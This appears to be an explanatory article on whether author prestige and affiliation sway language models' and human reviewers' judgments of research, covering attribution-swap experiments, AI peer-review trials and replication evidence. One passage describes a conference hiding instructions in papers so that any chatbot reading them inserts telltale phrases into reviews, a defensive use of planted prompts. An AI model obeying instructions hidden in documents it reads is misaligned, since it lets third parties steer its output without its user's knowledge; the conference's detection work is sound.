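# How author prestige and source attribution bias language models' judgments of research claims

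## What is tested when a claim is given a different author?

People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review scientific papers, summarise literatures and assess how well established a finding is. The models' judgments may depend partly on prestige, meaning the standing of an author, institution, laboratory or journal, apart from the content of the work. Researchers test for this by showing a model the same text under different names.

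*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the author's affiliation on ten research articles and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score them as a journal editor. In one version of a manuscript, the author worked at Harvard. In another, the same author worked at Bridgewater State University, a public university about 30 miles away that is not among the nationally ranked research universities. Across this pair and a similar one in California, the model gave scores about 1% lower when the author worked at the less famous university. The gap is small, but the manuscripts were otherwise identical, so their quality cannot explain it.

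### What a model does when it rates a paper

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, picking one and adding it to the end. To get a rating, a user pastes in a paper with an instruction such as "score this paper from 1 to 100", and the model continues with a number. Many current systems first write out long reasoning, or run code and search the web, but the number is still computed from the whole input. That input includes the byline (the line with the authors' names and affiliations) along with the methods and results, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the byline affects the rating.

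A model's hard rating is the single score it outputs, and its soft rating is the average of all possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that on a ten-point scale a model assigns a probability of 60% to the score 8 and 40% to the score 7. The most likely hard rating is 8, and the soft rating is 7.6. If a less prestigious byline changes these probabilities to 55% and 45%, the soft rating drops to 7.55, but the most likely hard rating is still 8. A tester who records one hard rating per version of the claim would probably miss this change.

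Users can ask a model to label a claim as established, contested or speculative instead of giving a number. The model produces this evidence label the same way it produces a number, by continuing the text.

### Single-blind and double-blind review

Human peer review has long had rules about who sees the authors' names. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. Double-blind review hides both identities.

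The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) tells authors who submit to its next conference to hide their identities by leaving out their names, affiliations and any thanks to funders, and by citing their own earlier papers in the third person, as if someone else had written them. The organisers may reject a paper that reveals who wrote it. AAAI also instructs reviewers not to try to identify the authors. But its rules allow authors to post a preprint (a public version that no journal or conference has reviewed) under their own names, so anyone who searches for the title may find out who they are.

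Whether a model judges a paper blind depends on what the user gives it. A conference can remove the names from a file before its software sends it to the model. But someone who uploads a published article to a chatbot and asks whether the main finding holds up usually reveals the authors, university and journal too.

### The attribution swap

An attribution swap tests a model by showing it the same text under different stated sources and comparing its verdicts. The basic procedure below includes details from Howell and colleagues.

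1. Fix the text. The tester removes the real authors' names and other marks of origin, such as the journal's name, and uses this stripped version in every run.
2. Change one attribute of the byline. Harvard becomes Bridgewater State, while the author's name and the instructions stay as they were. Testers who care about several attributes cross them: Howell and colleagues paired each of 40 invented names with each of four universities.
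3. Add a blinded condition, a version that shows no author or institution at all.
4. Run every version in a fresh session, so that the model cannot see its earlier answers.
5. Repeat. Models usually choose their output partly at random, and the same prompt can bring a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Howell and colleagues ran each combination of name, university and paper 50 times.
6. Compare within the same text. The tester sets the Harvard version of a paper against the Bridgewater version of that paper, never against a different paper, and then averages the differences.

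If a paper scores higher under a famous university's name than under an obscure one's, the famous name may have raised the score or the obscure one may have lowered it. The blinded condition, which removes the names, provides a baseline for telling which. The baseline is imperfect because a model might also react to the mere presence of an author, regardless of prestige.

This kind of test works better on models than on people, who remember what they have already read. The design comes from studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers résumés under different applicant names. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so the researchers use many different résumés, and the differences between them get mixed up with the effect of the name. Similarly, a reviewer who has read the Harvard version of a paper cannot then read the Bridgewater version afresh, so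 an experimenter has to give the two versions to separate groups and recruit enough people for the groups to balance out.

A model can judge each version of a claim with no record of the other, but only if the tester avoids features that carry information over, such as the stored memories in some chatbot apps. Howell and colleagues sent each request separately through OpenAI's API, which kept no history between requests.

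A model may still recognize a text from its training, however, and this can undo the blinding. When Howell and colleagues first removed the names from their ten articles, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of them. The journal had published the articles after the model's training data ended, but drafts and press coverage had circulated earlier. The researchers reworded titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. A tester who doesn't check whether the model can identify the author may be comparing a false byline with a true one that the model already associates with the text.

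Combining ten papers, 40 names, four universities and 50 repeats gives 80,000 verdicts on papers with a named author for each question put to the model. That is enough to measure how one model treats these ten papers. But the sample is still ten papers that a leading journal had already accepted, so more repeats would not show how the model treats weak work.

### Scores, decisions and evidence labels

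Changing the author can alter a model's quality score, its decision to accept or reject a paper, or its judgment that a claim is true or established. Most experiments measure scores and decisions. Their results don't by themselves show that a model that scores a Harvard paper higher is also more likely to judge the paper's claims true.

A change in scores may not change decisions, because a decision depends on a threshold. If a conference accepts papers that average 6 or more, a drop of 0.2 would cause a paper at 6.1 to be rejected but not a paper at 8. A test without borderline papers, those close enough to the threshold for a small shift to change the decision, may find a real effect on scores and none on decisions. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, less prestigious universities lowered the scores the model gave as editor but left its rate of outright rejection practically unchanged.

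A model can favour famous authors even if its acceptance rate stays the same when the author's name is changed. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than a quarter. If a model accepts every paper, swapping the names will show no effect of prestige on acceptance, however much the model favours famous authors, because a famous name can't raise the acceptance rate any further. Score compression, a reviewer's habit of giving good and bad papers nearly the same score, hides effects in a similar way.

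A quality score differs from an evidence label because it usually combines originality, importance, writing and soundness. A careful replication may score poorly for originality even though it does a lot to establish a claim, and a bold first result may score highly while its claim remains speculative. If a Harvard byline raises a score, the model may be treating the finding as more likely to be true, or the paper as more important or more likely to be cited, but the score alone doesn't show which. Howell and colleagues asked their model about quality and rejection, but not whether a finding was correct.

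Source sensitivity is how much a model's verdict changes when only the stated source changes, and evidence sensitivity is how much it changes when only the quality of the evidence changes. A model can be highly sensitive to both. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 models medical papers with planted methodological errors, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of them, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. Human reviewers found 27% in a similar 2008 study, though many may have stopped reading once they had one good reason to reject the paper. A model this good at finding flaws clearly responds to the evidence, but it might still penalize a flaw less when the paper carries a famous name. Testing for this requires varying both the evidence and the source in the same experiment.

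### How much reviewing models now do

AI reviewing has grown quickly, both with and without permission. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, according to News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges*. Most used them for drafting and summarising, and only about 19% used them to assess methods, statistics or experimental design. The editors of the journal *Organization Science* ran an AI detector over five years of reviews and found some AI use in more than 30%, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026). Bans do not fully stop the practice. The International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in the papers it sent out, so that any chatbot reading them would insert telltale phrases into the review. This caught about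 2% of authors, who had to review in return for submitting, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

The largest official trial was at AAAI's 2026 conference, which added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. In a voluntary survey that drew 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

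Author prestige had little opportunity to have an effect in this trial, because the papers were anonymous and the AI gave no scores or recommendations. However, the system could search the web while it assessed a paper's significance, and it might have found a signed preprint. The organisers checked finished reviews for remarks that revealed the authors, but this check would miss a name that influenced the assessment without appearing in the review. Among reviewers and the senior committee members above them, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

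In October 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, by the Harvard researchers King and Worthington (2026), made a stronger case for relying on models. They took 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts, and the 134 reviews those experts had written. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers with the names removed. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews and chose the AI review in every pair. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

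Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges did not have the papers in front of them and so may have rewarded form over substance. This is partly right, since the overall ranking was based on the reviews alone. But King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The AI reviews also stayed ahead when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner notes a narrower limit that matters more here. The Harvard service is meant to help authors improve their drafts, so the results do not cover reviews meant to help editors decide what to publish.

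The manuscripts carried no names, so the study also can't show what effect a byline would have had. This matters for one of its policy proposals. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, King and Worthington suggest that some journals could drop routine human reviews and have editors judge a dossier submitted by the author. It would contain the paper, an AI review that the author generates with the journal's official prompt, and the author's reply to that review. Authors would give their own papers to the model, so one at a famous university could leave the affiliation on the first page unless the journal prohibited it.

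## How much do famous names sway human reviewers?

Human reviewers are the natural baseline for judging how biased a model is, and a famous name can greatly change their verdicts. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied the author name shown on a finance pater written by two members of their team, who worked at the same university institute. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A finance journal's editor, who also belonged to the team, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. Some of those who accepted saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

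The main comparison covers 313 reviews by people whose invitations named no author, so an author's name could not have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Compared with the blinded condition, Smith's name lowered the rate of rejection recommendations by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by about 17. A shift of this size could easily decide whether a paper is published, because 93% of the papers that received a revision request in the first round at this journal were eventually published.

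Reviewers also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name than when they saw no name, and less strongly when they saw Inoua's, although the drop for Inoua was only just statistically significant. The evidence labels that users ask models for are more like this judgment than like an overall recommendation.

Many journals name the author in the invitation, and this changes who reviews. In two further versions of the experiment, the invitation named either Smith or Inoua. Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Of the reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation, 52% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw it only later. The 52% is close to the 48% for the anonymous version, so the penalty for being unknown was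 no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. A model reviews whatever a user gives it, so an unknown author doesn't benefit from reviewers choosing which papers to take.

Huber and colleagues think that reviewers assumed, consciously or not, that a laureate's paper was better. They doubt that reviewers were helping a friend or seeking favour, because few would have known Smith personally and the reports were anonymous. But their data cannot confirm this explanation. They also acknowledge that racial bias may explain part of the gap, because Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned. And a single paper under a Nobel laureate's name is an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary differences in prestige.

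### Leniency or inattention

A reviewer who trusts a famous author might read less carefully and miss errors, or might notice them and forgive them. Okike and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities at an orthopaedics journal in 2014 and 2015, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). They planted five subtle errors in a fabricated manuscript. Some reviewers received it under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and others with no names.

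Among the 119 reviewers, 87% of those who saw the famous names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike said that the famous names raised ratings by around one point on a ten-point scale, with significant differences in seven of eight categories. Reviewers who saw the names also gave the methods higher marks, although the methods were identical.

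The number of errors reviewers found did not differ. The team had expected famous names to make reviewers miss more errors, according to the trial's registry entry, the University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*. The result therefore points towards leniency, because reviewers judged the famous authors' paper more kindly despite finding as many errors in it.

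However, both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. A famous name could hardly lower a count that small, so the test could have missed a modest loss of attention. Okike suggested that the reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues. The same test would be more informative with a reviewer that catches most planted errors, as the best models now do.

The experiment also had no version with an obscure author. Huber and colleagues point out that some of the difference may therefore come from hiding the names. Reviewers might be harsher towards any anonymous paper.

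### Experiments on real submissions

Conference experiments cover far more papers and less extreme differences in prestige. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 submissions to a conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers of each paper saw the authors' names and affiliations, and two others saw neither. The researchers used the blind reviewers' ratings as a measure of each paper's quality and tested whether prestige predicted the other reviewers' recommendations after controlling for that measure.

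Among papers of the same measured quality, those with a famous author had 1.63 times the odds of a positive recommendation. "Famous" meant having at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers with an author from a top-50 university, and 2.10 times as high for those with an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have a 20% chance of a positive recommendation, a famous author would raise that chance to about 29%, and an author from one of the four companies would raise it to about 34%.

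These estimates may be too high. The two blind reviewers of a paper often disagreed (the correlation between their ratings was 0.38), so their average is a rough measure of quality. Suppose famous authors write better papers, and the blind ratings capture only part of the difference. Reviewers who saw the names but ignored them would still rate these papers higher than the blind ratings predict, and the analysis would count this as bias.

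The reviewers also influenced which papers they received by bidding for the ones they wanted. Those who could see authors' names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues note that someone who bids for a paper because they know the author's earlier work may differ from someone who bids because of the title.

Uchida's experiment at a computational neuroscience conference, reported in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (2025), avoids both problems. Uchida randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two blind and two non-blind reviewers and compared the two sets of scores. The reviewers read only a short description and a two-page summary, and the non-blind ones saw names without affiliations, so they had to recognise the authors or look them up.

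Submissions from the top 20 universities scored 0.79 points higher on a ten-point scale than those from lower-ranked ones when reviewers saw the names, and 0.54 points higher when they didn't. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the submissions themselves. The remaining 0.25 points is the estimated effect of the names, which could be due to chance after Uchida corrects for testing several traits. The evidence of bias against students is somewhat stronger. Papers submitted by students scored 0.53 points lower than others when names were visible and 0.18 points lower when they were hidden.

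Uchida also collected the papers' citations five years later. The blind scores predicted citations as well as the non-blind scores did, so seeing the names did not noticeably help reviewers pick out papers that others would cite.

More prestige does not always bring a larger advantage. In a randomised trial of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when authors' names were hidden. Yet hiding names made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, or at colleges and low-ranked universities. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary of the trial, the authors who did better with their names visible were at mid-tier institutions, outside academia or abroad. Uchida's results hint at a similar pattern. Blinding mostly lowered the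 scores of applicants from universities ranked 6 to 20, rather than the top five, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

### Weak, absent and reversed effects

The largest experiment on affiliations found that they had almost no effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate an abstract from their own field. The researchers kept the text the same but attributed it to a prestigious US university, a less prestigious US university or a less prestigious university abroad. The scientists rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total of 4 to 20 points, and said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would select the abstract for a conference.

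Across all fields, the data were compatible with a difference of at most about 0.28 points in the total score, in either direction. Only two of 36 comparisons within individual fields were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. In one of these, political scientists were less likely to select the abstract for a conference when it came from the more prestigious US university, the opposite of a bias toward prestige.

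This is compatible with the finance experiment, which varied the author but not the university. A Nobel laureate's name carries much more information about the author than a university's name does. The reviewers in the finance experiment were also advising a real journal on a full manuscript, while the scientists in the survey were rating an abstract with nothing at stake. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that bias might be larger in real decisions. They also asked everyone to read the abstract carefully, so they could not detect readers who would normally skip work from obscure universities.

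Howell and colleagues found a 1% gap in GPT-4o-mini's scores. The survey is a better human comparison for this gap than the study with the laureate, because the survey and Howell and colleagues' experiment both varied the university rather than the person. On the survey's scale, 1% of even the highest possible score is 0.2 points, which is within the range consistent with the human data. The survey therefore can't show that the model is more biased than scientists are.

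Evidence from real decisions on abstracts is less reassuring. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) describes how the American Heart Association showed reviewers the authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001, then began to hide them. According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary of the results, which cover some 13,000 abstracts, prestigious US institutions had a larger advantage over less prestigious ones when reviewers could see where the work came from. But the comparison is between different years, so other changes in the submissions or the reviewers might have contributed.

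Reviewers may even hold prominent authors to a higher standard. Huber and colleagues describe a study by Card and DellaVigna (2020), who compared reviewers' recommendations at four leading economics journals with the citations the papers later received. Papers by prolific authors were cited more than others with similar recommendations. Card and DellaVigna concluded that reviewers and editors demanded more of prolific authors. After surveying economists, they rejected the alternative explanation that well-known authors get cited more for work of the same quality. The study was not an experiment, so its conclusion depends on how well citations measure quality.

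### Noise and failed blinding

Reviewers disagree so much that a changed verdict is weak evidence of bias on its own. In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Many people took this as proof that reviewers judge the name rather than the work. But Huber and colleagues object that the experiment had no comparison group. If acceptance were random, journals would reject many of the papers they had once accepted, even with the original names attached.

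In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues had 530 conference submissions reviewed both with and without the authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, though they attribute part of this difference to noise rather than to the names. Visible names helped papers with senior co-authors, but also papers whose first author was a PhD student, the opposite of Uchida's result for students.

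Reviewers can also work out who wrote a blinded paper. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, a randomised trial in internal medicine, blinding succeeded for only 73% of reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues cite software from 2003 that could identify a paper's authors 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 published papers.

The *American Economic Review* adopted double-blind review after Blank's experiment, and its editor at the time credited her findings, according to Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* In 2011 the American Economic Association dropped the policy for all its journals, partly because search engines made it hard to keep authors anonymous, according to Crooked Timber's *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review* (2011).

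If blind reviewers recognise a famous author and favour the paper, the blinded scores rise and the experiment underestimates the effect of the name. Uchida checked for this by excluding the 17% of submissions that were available online and, separately, the reviews whose writers had correctly guessed the author. Neither exclusion changed the conclusions much. Most guesses were wrong, but guessing was optional, so the reviewers who guessed may not have been typical. Huber and colleagues kept their finance paper offline until they had collected every review.

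## When is an author's reputation good evidence for a claim?

An author's reputation is useful evidence when a reader knows nothing about a claim except who made it. Researchers with a good record in a field usually have reasons for what they say about it, so their word alone makes a claim more likely to be true. Someone reading a one-line summary of a finding is in roughly this position, as is a language model asked about a claim without being given the paper.

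An author's reputation is weaker evidence for a claim once the reader can see the reasons behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called this principle "argument screens off authority" in a blog post of that name, published on 14 December 2007 according to *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist more. But if both then present equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage. Reputation mattered mainly as a sign that good arguments existed, and the listener can now judge the arguments directly.

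In probability theory, one fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Learning that it is night raises the chance that the pavement is slippery. But someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day. In the same way, if the argument fully screens off the expert's opinion:

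P(claim is true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky thinks that authority always carries some weight. Technical detail may impress readers who cannot follow the argument, but it does not help them judge the claim. Experts are also more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a difficult step may take decades of experience.

A research paper is its authors' own account of what they did, and readers usually can't see the analyses they tried and dropped, the mistakes in their code, or whether they collected the data at all. An author's reputation may be evidence about these things even after a reader has studied the whole paper closely.

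### Working through the odds

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives its odds afterward.

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1:1, a 50% chance of being true. The author's reputation, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the paper's evidence has a ratio of 10. These invented numbers illustrate how much the claim's final probability depends on how a reader combines the two.

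| What the reader counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 2:1 | 67% |
| Evidence alone | 10:1 | 91% |
| Evidence, and reputation at full strength | 20:1 | 95% |
| Evidence, and what reputation adds to it | 12:1 | 92% |

The 95% is right only if reputation and evidence are independent signs of the truth. If reputable authors are more often right only because they produce better evidence, and the reader has already seen it, then doubling the odds counts the evidence twice. The correct ratio for reputation is the one found among claims with equally good evidence. If reputation adds no information beyond the evidence, that ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 91%.

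The last row uses a residual ratio of 1.2 to allow for errors or fraud that readers can't detect from the text. A simple model shows what this ratio might mean. Suppose an honest and competent report of this kind would make the claim 95% likely to be true, while one with a hidden fatal flaw would provide no evidence and leave it at 50%. If 9% of such reports have a hidden flaw, the claim is about 91% likely to be true. If only 6% of those by reputable authors do, their claims are about 92% likely to be true. In this model, a reputation that indicates a third fewer hidden flaws raises the probability by about one percentage point.

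The same ratio has more effect when the evidence is balanced. A ratio of 1.2 raises a claim's probability from 50% to about 55%, which could matter for a borderline paper. The ratio could also be below 1 if famous authors made more hidden errors than others, perhaps because they publish more surprising results.

### Does reputation predict replication?

Researchers can test whether an author's reputation is good evidence for a claim by repeating published studies and checking whether the original authors' reputation predicts which results hold up.

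For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the 97 that had originally reported a positive result, 35 gave a statistically significant result in the same direction the second time. The correlation between replication and the original team's experience and expertise was −0.07, which is close to zero and slightly negative, so results from more experienced and expert teams were not more likely to replicate.

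The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better. One measure of that strength is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Lower values mean stronger evidence. Of the results with an original p-value below 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04. We would expect this pattern if reputation adds little once the evidence is known. However, a residual ratio of 1.2 would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, and 97 studies are too few to rule that out.

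In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) left open the possibility that reputation helps predict whether a finding will replicate. They trained a statistical model on 131 replications in psychology and economics, using features of each study that included how many authors it had and how successful they had been. The model predicted about 70% of outcomes correctly. The most useful features were the p-value, the effect size and a measure of statistical power calculated from them, but a version that used only the p-value and effect size was less accurate. Altmejd and colleagues think this suggests that other features, possibly including experience, carry some information, though they caution that accuracy varied too much to be sure. The extra features also included the length of the paper and the type of effect, so the gain can't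 be credited to the authors' reputations.

In a larger study, *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of more than 14,000 papers was to replicate. Papers by authors with more publications and citations got higher estimates, but the prestige of the author's university made no difference.

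These are a model's predictions, though, not actual replications. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 studies used to train the model. They also found that the model's estimates rose with the number of nouns in a paper and fell with the number of named people, places and organisations. If experienced authors write in a style the model has learned to associate with replication, the higher estimates for their papers may partly reflect that style.

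In one field of biology, claims from prestigious universities were contradicted more often. A project led by Bruno Lemaitre at the Swiss university EPFL followed up 1,006 major claims about fruit fly immunity, from 400 papers published up to 2011. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* reports that later work had contradicted 15.8% of the claims from top-50 universities and 3.9% of those from institutions outside the rankings, such as hospitals and research institutes. The difference remained after the team adjusted for the journal and for characteristics of the authors.

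Part of this gap may arise because other laboratories are more likely to check a claim from a famous university, and so more likely to find that it is wrong. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the main analysis grouped untested claims with verified ones, which makes institutions whose claims are rarely checked look more reliable than they are. Leaving out the untested claims weakened the association but did not eliminate it. The project's own experiments also accounted for more than half of the contradicted claims, and the team had chosen most of the claims it tested because they looked suspicious.

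Relevant experience may be better evidence for a claim than general prestige. The number of papers an author had published did not predict whether a claim failed. But among laboratory heads who entered the field after 1995, later work contradicted 3.5% of claims from those who had trained in another fly-immunity laboratory and 8.2% from those who had not. This difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for other factors. EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* says that problems were most common among researchers from outside the field or with only a passing interest in it.

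Famous researchers might also be better at running experiments, and so get results that others can't. If so, replications by researchers with more impressive records should find larger effects. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) found no such pattern in 100 replications of five studies.

All these projects studied published work, which may distort the comparison. If journals accept weaker papers from famous authors, as the finance experiment with the Nobel laureate suggests they might, reputation will look less informative among published papers than it is among drafts. If editors demand more from prolific authors, as Card and DellaVigna concluded, reputation would look more informative than it is. On present evidence, an author's record in the same field may deserve a little weight after a reader has examined the support for a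 claim, but there is no good evidence that the university's name deserves any.

### Credit that builds on itself

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to receive a disproportionate share of the credit. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) also cite later work showing that winning grants early can bring further resources, regardless of demonstrated merit.

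A reader who treats reputation as evidence may count the same early success several times. Suppose an author has a post at a top university, papers in famous journals and many citations, and a reader gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three were independent, together they would raise the odds that a claim is true from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. But if an early grant led to the post, the post helped the author publish in the journals, and publishing there led to the citations, the three together may be little stronger as evidence than one alone. The odds would then be close to 2:1, or 67%.

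Peer review does not fully remove the influence of an author's reputation. In the finance experiment, reviewers were much more favourable to the same paper when it carried the laureate's name. A favourable review is therefore weaker evidence for a famous author's paper than for an unknown author's, because a famous author is more likely to get one for a poor paper.

Prestige can bring a study publicity even when its findings are unreliable. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* examines 47 studies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that newspapers covered in the 1990s. Studies from more prestigious universities received more coverage. Yet of the ten studies with the most coverage, only two held up. Later research refuted three and substantially weakened four, and the main conclusion of the remaining one looks unlikely.

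An author can keep most of the citations for a finding long after other researchers have reason to doubt it. According to *Pandora's Box*, papers that failed to replicate in three replication projects had more citations than those that succeeded. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure reduced their citations by an average of 14%.

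### Bias or useful information?

Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave slightly lower scores to papers from less prestigious universities, which they called bias. They accept that an affiliation can carry information about an author's resources and track record. But the manuscripts in their experiment were identical, so they argue that the affiliation gave the model no further information about the work, and that any effect it had on the score came from its status rather than its value as evidence.

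This argument overlooks that the same text can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on its source. Howell and colleagues knew that the affiliations meant nothing because they had assigned them, but the model lacked this information. It saw one paper with one affiliation in each session and could not check the data behind either version. A careful human reader in that position might reasonably think that one university's paper was slightly less likely to contain a hidden error, so sensitivity to the source is not irrational in itself.

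The defence is weaker for this experiment. The model had to rate the quality of a manuscript, and most of what makes a manuscript good is visible on the page. Hidden errors matter more when judging whether a finding is true, which Howell and colleagues did not ask the model to do. The defence also depends on prestigious universities producing fewer hidden errors, which the replication studies don't support.

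The differences between fields are also a problem for the defence. If affiliation stands in for what the text cannot show, it should matter most where readers can check least. Howell and colleagues tentatively explain a possible effect on rejections in biology this way, since biology depends on expensive laboratories and technical support, whereas social scientists more often use public data and shared methods. But in the model's scores as editor, the penalty for less prestigious universities was largest in the social sciences.

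Howell and colleagues also answer the defence that an editor with few places to fill may turn down a paper that seems weaker because a stronger one from a leading laboratory is likely to arrive soon. They reply that the model judged each paper alone, with no limit on acceptances and nothing to lose by accepting. The effect on rejections was also statistically fragile. The lower quality score was the more reliable finding, and the prospect of better papers later is no reason to give a paper a lower score.

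That reply answers the argument about the queue, but not the argument from hidden errors, which applies even to a single paper judged alone. An experimenter could test which side is right by telling the model that the affiliation was chosen at random. A model that was using affiliation as evidence should then ignore it. If the model still favoured Harvard, it would be biased in Howell and colleagues' sense.

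Even accurate information about reputation can do harm when several readers use it in turn. Suppose the residual ratio is 1.2, and a model, a reviewer and an editor each apply it to the same paper, unaware that the others have too. The odds rise from 10:1 to about 17:1 instead of 12:1. Hiding the author's name from the model and the reviewer would let the editor count reputation just once. This is a reason for blinding even if reputation is informative.

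### What reputation can add to an evidence label

Reputation can make a speculative claim more plausible, though the claim remains speculative until someone tests it. If a researcher has often been right about similar questions, their untested idea may deserve to be tested sooner than if it came from a stranger.

A small residual ratio changes the probability most when a claim is contested, with good studies pointing in different directions. A model might reasonably give the better-regarded team a slightly higher chance of being right. But that doesn't settle the disagreement, so the claim should stay labeled "contested" until new evidence resolves it or someone explains why the results differ.

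A claim is "established" only if other researchers have tested it with their own evidence and it has held up. Publication in a respected journal is not enough. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that a team tried to replicate positive findings from 164 papers in well-known social science journals and succeeded for about 49% of them. In the fruit-fly project, 24% of the major claims still had no independent test. The project's team had tested 14 previously untested claims itself, chosen because they were easy to test rather than because they looked doubtful, and seven failed. Protzko and Schooler argue in *No relationship between researcher successful productivity and replicability* that other scientists should question a result if only the laboratory that discovered it can reproduce it.

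A good replication can also move the odds much further than the author's reputation, which changed the probability of the claim in the earlier example by one percentage point. Suppose the replication has a 90% chance of succeeding if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and raises the claim's probability from 91% to over 99%, while failure lowers it to about 51%.

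A high probability is therefore not enough to call a claim "established". A claim can be 92% likely to be true because of one strong paper by a famous author, even though nobody else has confirmed it. Changing the byline does not change whether independent confirmation exists, so a model that calls the same claim "established" under one author's name and "speculative" under another's has given at least one wrong label.

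## Do models score a paper higher when it comes from a top university?

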